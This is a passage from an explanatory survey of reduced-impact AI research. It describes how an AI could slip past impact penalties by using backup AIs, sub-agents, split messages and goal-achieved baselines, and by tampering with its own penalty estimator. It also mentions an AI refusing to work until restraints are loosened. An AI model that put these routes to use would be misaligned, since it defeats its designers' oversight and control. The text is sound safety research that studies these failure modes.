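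Both designs need the oracle to care only about its current question. Otherwise it could give a series of individually harmless answers that together lead to its release. Separate oracles can do the same if the designers can't check one answer before asking for the next. Suppose any 5-bit message is safe, but the designers need 10 bits to identify one of 1,024 answers. They could get 5 bits from each of two oracles, but the combined message might not be safe.

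### Why a larger goal gives more cover

Holding a successful result fixed, instead of the message, penalizes unusual harm. But *The AI, the best human advisor* warns that the larger the goal's own impact, the more room the AI has to hide other impacts inside it.

This happens because nobody can predict exactly what a large success would do. Let the yearly number of deaths in the baseline follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and suppose the AI's plan adds h deaths but matches the baseline otherwise. If Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, the total variation distance between the two is:

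$$d = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{h}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

The table uses invented values of σ and a plan that kills 100,000 people.

| Goal | Uncertainty about yearly deaths (σ) | Penalty distance for 100,000 extra deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Cure one patient | 100,000 | 0.38 |
| Cure a common cancer | 300,000 | 0.13 |
| Cure all cancer | 1,000,000 | 0.04 |

With success worth 1 and μ = 10, killing 100,000 people to cure one patient would incur a penalty of 3.8, so the AI would stay idle. If the goal were to cure all cancer, the penalty would be only 0.4, and the plan would score 0.6.

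Designers could raise μ above 25 to rule this plan out, but that would also rule out a real cure that differed from the baseline by the same 0.04. More detailed variables would help, such as a separate count of deaths from poisoning, which would still be easy to predict after a cancer cure. The hardest harms to catch would be those a real cure might also cause, such as deaths from a drug's side effects.

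### When a second AI would do the job anyway

Yudkowsky describes two AIs that share a task, each of which will do all of it if the other fails. Each predicts that if it did nothing, the other would do almost exactly the same work in its place. Each therefore measures its own impact as close to zero, even if together they transform the world. Yudkowsky credits Armstrong with noticing this first.

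The more reliable the backup, the smaller the penalty. Suppose an AI plans to cure cancer and take over the power grid, and a backup would do the same with probability r if the AI never started. The baseline then matches the AI's world with probability r, so the distance between them is 1 − r and the penalty is μ(1 − r). At μ = 1,000, a backup that works 99% of the time leaves a penalty of 10. One that works 99.95% of the time leaves a penalty of 0.5, so a success worth 1 outweighs the penalty even though the plan includes the takeover.

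The designers in this example use the ordinary inaction baseline and don't condition on a message or a success. The baseline still includes the finished task, because the backup would complete it. In this way, a real alternative cause turns an inaction baseline into a goal-achieved one. The designers want this if the cause is a university about to release its own cure, because the AI's cure then adds little to the penalty. But if the cause is another AI of the same design, the baseline includes whatever that AI would have done.

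| What the backup would do | Distance if the AI only cures cancer | Distance if it also takes over the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Only cure cancer | 0 | 1 |
| Cure cancer and take over the grid | 1 | 0 |

If both AIs are harmless, neither has a reason to change. The same is true if both are harmful, because the penalty would then fall on whichever one behaved well.

The people who run the AI can create a backup without meaning to, because they will probably try again if it doesn't start. One critic of the measure pointed out that if every AI they might start would destroy the world, destroying the world counts as low impact. Somebody suggested waiting before the second attempt. The critic replied that with a three-month wait, both AIs could build a device that goes off four months after the first one's scheduled start, so the world would end on the same day whichever AI had run. Armstrong and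 Levinstein mention the restart problem in a footnote and suggest adapting another of Armstrong's methods so that the AI ignores future attempts to turn it on, but they don't work this out.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also have to rule out backups. If an erasure hides the first oracle's answer, the designers must not put the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle might foresee this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer, which would defeat the purpose of the erasure.

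An AI could also build its own backup, but whether it gains by this depends on when the comparison starts. If the baseline is a world where the AI never ran, it doesn't include the backup, so anything the backup does counts as the AI's impact. If the designers start a new comparison for each task, a backup built during the first task is already part of the baseline for the second. The penalty for the first task might not prevent the AI from building the backup, since a dormant program on one computer changes very little. Designers could make the AI minimize its impact over all its tasks together, but Yudkowsky notes that it might then try to influence its programmers to give it tasks with less impact.

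### Sub-agents

A backup is a kind of sub-agent, which is anything an AI creates to pursue goals on its behalf. Armstrong's post *The subagent problem is really hard* explains why sub-agents defeat so many safety measures. An oracle that doesn't try to leave its box can still plan to create a copy of itself outside. An AI that will switch itself off has no reason to switch off its sub-agents.

Designers can't simply forbid sub-agents, because nobody knows how to define one. Armstrong asks whether the definition should include a corporation, an employee, or an idea that spreads and changes how people behave. In *Tackling the subagent problem preliminary analysis*, he warns that any imperfect definition gives the AI an incentive to build something just outside it. Suppose the rule is that the AI must have no lasting influence if somebody destroys it. The AI could then build powerful sub-agents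 that undo their work if the AI is destroyed, and do whatever they like if it isn't.

Impact penalties avoid some of this because they don't have to identify the sub-agent. If the measured variables describe the whole world, the penalty is the same whether the AI or its robot changed them. Penalties on the AI's own abilities are easier to evade. In 2020, Armstrong analyzed a gridworld where an agent was penalized for changes in its ability to reach a red button, measured against the stepwise baseline. The agent builds a robot programmed to keep the agent's chances of reaching the button exactly as they were if the agent ever heads for it. The agent then does nothing, so it gets no further penalty, and the robot is free to act. Armstrong found that with a fixed inaction baseline and a long list of world variables, an agent could still build such a robot but couldn't use it to escape the penalty.

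Goal-achieved baselines should have the same advantage, as long as the sub-agent acts outside the exemption. But if the AI's message contains the sub-agent's program, the baseline contains the sub-agent too.

### Many AIs with a low impact each

In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong considered running a million reduced-impact AIs so that no single run would matter much to society. This would lower the measured impact of each one, but not their combined impact. If each of a thousand AIs accepts an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

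Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. *Reduced impact AI* had already covered the easy case, in which a second AI will run whatever the first one does. It is then present in both worlds and cancels out. For the harder cases, Armstrong's post *Utility vs Probability* explains how indifference works. Let Y be the event that another AI is on. The expected score of an action a is:

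$$P(Y)\,u(a \mid Y) + P(\neg Y)\,u(a \mid \neg Y)$$

If the designers multiply all scores in the Y worlds by zero, only the second term remains. The AI then ranks its actions as if it were certain the other AI was off, even if it knows the chance of this is one in a million.

A commenter objected that this leads to exactly the same behaviour as giving the AI a false belief, and asked why it should be safe if false beliefs are dangerous. Armstrong admitted that it mainly felt safer, because the proposals for false beliefs had all seemed to fail. He added that changing one probability means adjusting many related ones, whereas a change to the scores is automatically consistent.

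The method works as described only if the AI can't affect Y. An AI that can score only when the other AI is off has a good reason to turn it off. Designers can remove this incentive by adding a constant to the scores in the Y worlds, so that the AI expects the same score whether or not Y happens. But the right constant depends on the AI's estimates, and later events can make the AI prefer one outcome again. In Armstrong's example, Y is the result of a coin flip, and the AI is indifferent to it until someone it dislikes bets on the coin.

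Indifference does help with backups. An AI that assumes its backup is off can no longer treat the backup's actions as part of the baseline, and it has nothing to gain by sending half of a dangerous message and relying on another AI for the rest. But indifference doesn't help when small harms add up. Suppose a thousand AIs each release one unit of waste into a river whose fish can survive 500 units. No AI has a reason to hold back, because its one unit is harmless if it assumes it is alone, and the fish will die anyway if it takes the other 999 into account. Under a baseline in which none of the thousand AIs ran, the dead fish would incur a penalty, but no single AI could lower it by holding back.

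### A laser aimed by two AIs

Armstrong also used indifference to design a rival to the exempted message. In *High impact from low impact*, an asteroid is heading for Earth and two AIs have to aim the laser. Armstrong and Levinstein call them Alice and Bob. Alice supplies the x-coordinate on the assumption that Bob is off, and Bob supplies the y-coordinate on the assumption that Alice is off. If X and Y are the events that turn them on, Alice's penalty is:

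$$R_{\text{Alice}} = d\big(P(V \mid X, \neg Y),\; P(V \mid \neg X, \neg Y)\big)$$

In both of these worlds the laser lacks a correct y-coordinate, so it misses and the asteroid hits. Sending the right x-coordinate changes almost nothing, so Alice incurs little penalty for it. Bob reasons the same way about the y-coordinate. In reality both AIs are on, and the laser destroys the asteroid. The designers don't exempt any message from the penalty, so in principle it still covers anything dangerous Alice puts in hers.

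One commenter pointed out that Alice must give some probability to people finding the y-coordinate in another way. This limits how large μ can be. If a random source replaces Bob's answer with one of 1,024 possible values, Alice's coordinate saves the Earth with probability 1/1,024. Assuming a correct coordinate is worth 1, she will send hers only if μ is below 1,024. If astronomers have a 1% chance of working out the y-coordinate themselves, μ has to be below 100.

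The method can also handle a yes-or-no question, which can't be split into halves. Designers can pair it with a second question that is hard but inconsequential and equally likely to have either answer. They ask one AI for the answer to the second question and the other AI whether the two questions have the same answer. They learn nothing about the first question from either reply alone, but can work out its answer from both.

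A worse problem is that Alice plans for a world the asteroid is about to hit. Another commenter imagined her starting a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware, taking money only from people who wouldn't want it back before the impact. Given ¬Y, the asteroid wipes out the effects of the fraud, but in reality it misses and the damage remains. The comet baseline with an exempted message doesn't have this flaw, because the Earth survives in both worlds it compares.

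Even a coordinate that seems harmless may be unsafe. In a comment on Armstrong's 2017 announcement of the paper, Vanessa Kosoy argued that if designers had a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they could use a much safer AI that only does mathematics. If the AI has to work out the physics itself, the "correct" x-coordinate might affect the world in a way the designers never considered.

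### When the two AIs can see each other

The laser works as long as Alice and Bob only calculate numbers in isolation. Armstrong and Levinstein say it fails if they are robots that can move around and notice each other. Alice would have to act as if Bob were off while watching him work. Like the jurors who had to disregard something they had heard, she would look for a complicated explanation of what she saw, and nobody can say how she would then behave.

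The design can fail even if Alice doesn't see Bob herself. Armstrong's follow-up post, *High impact from low impact continued*, identifies this "critical flaw". Alice could build a robot that sends the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. Her penalty covers only the worlds where Bob is off, so it doesn't limit what the robot does in the real world, where Bob is on.

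Armstrong's tentative repair relies on the robot's good behaviour in the worlds that Alice does care about. She can't foresee everything the robot will meet there, so it has to be safe in general. If it behaves the same way whether or not Bob is on, it should also be safe in reality. The designers could therefore add a third term to Alice's score that penalises her if a hypothetical superintelligence studying her output could tell that it mattered whether Bob was on.

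Armstrong and Levinstein consider having Alice develop general concepts of low impact, such as "don't take over the world", and pass them on to the robot. But a concept can fit every case in one set of worlds and mean something terrible in another. Their example is "nothing happens if Bob is off, and a nuclear war starts if Bob is on", which counts as low impact whenever Bob is off. This concept looks artificial, but they know of no easy way to rule out concepts like it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty with "grue", a made-up word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far fits "grue" as well as it fits "green".

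*Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* tries to exclude these concepts by requiring that Alice's variables can't be split into more natural ones that depend more strongly on whether an AI is on. It also makes the task less extreme. Aiming the laser correctly now reduces the odds of an impact only by a factor of about 10, so the worlds with and without a correct shot differ less.

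### An AI that can change its own penalty

In all of these designs, the AI estimates its own penalty, R. A goal such as making paperclips depends only on how the world turns out, but R also depends on the probabilities that the AI's reasoner P′ assigns. The AI can therefore reduce R either by having less impact or by changing how it estimates its impact.

Suppose an AI is considering plan two from the comet example, in which it copies itself to another computer for a penalty of 0.899. If the designers define P′ as whatever a certain module outputs, the AI could replace the module with one that always gives the two worlds equal probabilities. R would fall to zero, and the AI could copy itself without a penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want P′ defined abstractly, as a procedure rather than as "that box over there". The AI would then judge the replacement with its existing procedure,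 which predicts that the copy will exist whatever the new module outputs. The penalty would stay at 0.899, so the AI would gain nothing by replacing the module.

This protection can fail if part of the estimate happens elsewhere in the program. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of the software that prepares the inputs for P′. If the definition of R doesn't cover that software, the AI could change the software to filter out any data about copies of itself.

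A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* suggested that the AI might leave evidence designed to deceive or corrupt P, the idealized investigator. Armstrong replied that nobody ever builds P, so the AI can't damage it physically, but agreed that the security of P′ deserved more thought. The same commenter pointed out that if designers start with a high penalty weight λ and lower it until the AI does something useful, an AI that cares about later versions could refuse to work until λ was too low to restrain it. Armstrong thought that methods for preventing AIs from cooperating across time might stop this.

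More generally, Armstrong and Levinstein think any goal that isn't a utility function is unstable, because an agent with such a goal will try to change it. They left open what a penalty like R would become after an AI had modified itself many times. Armstrong planned to study this in later papers, hoping to rewrite low impact as a utility function that an AI would have no reason to change.
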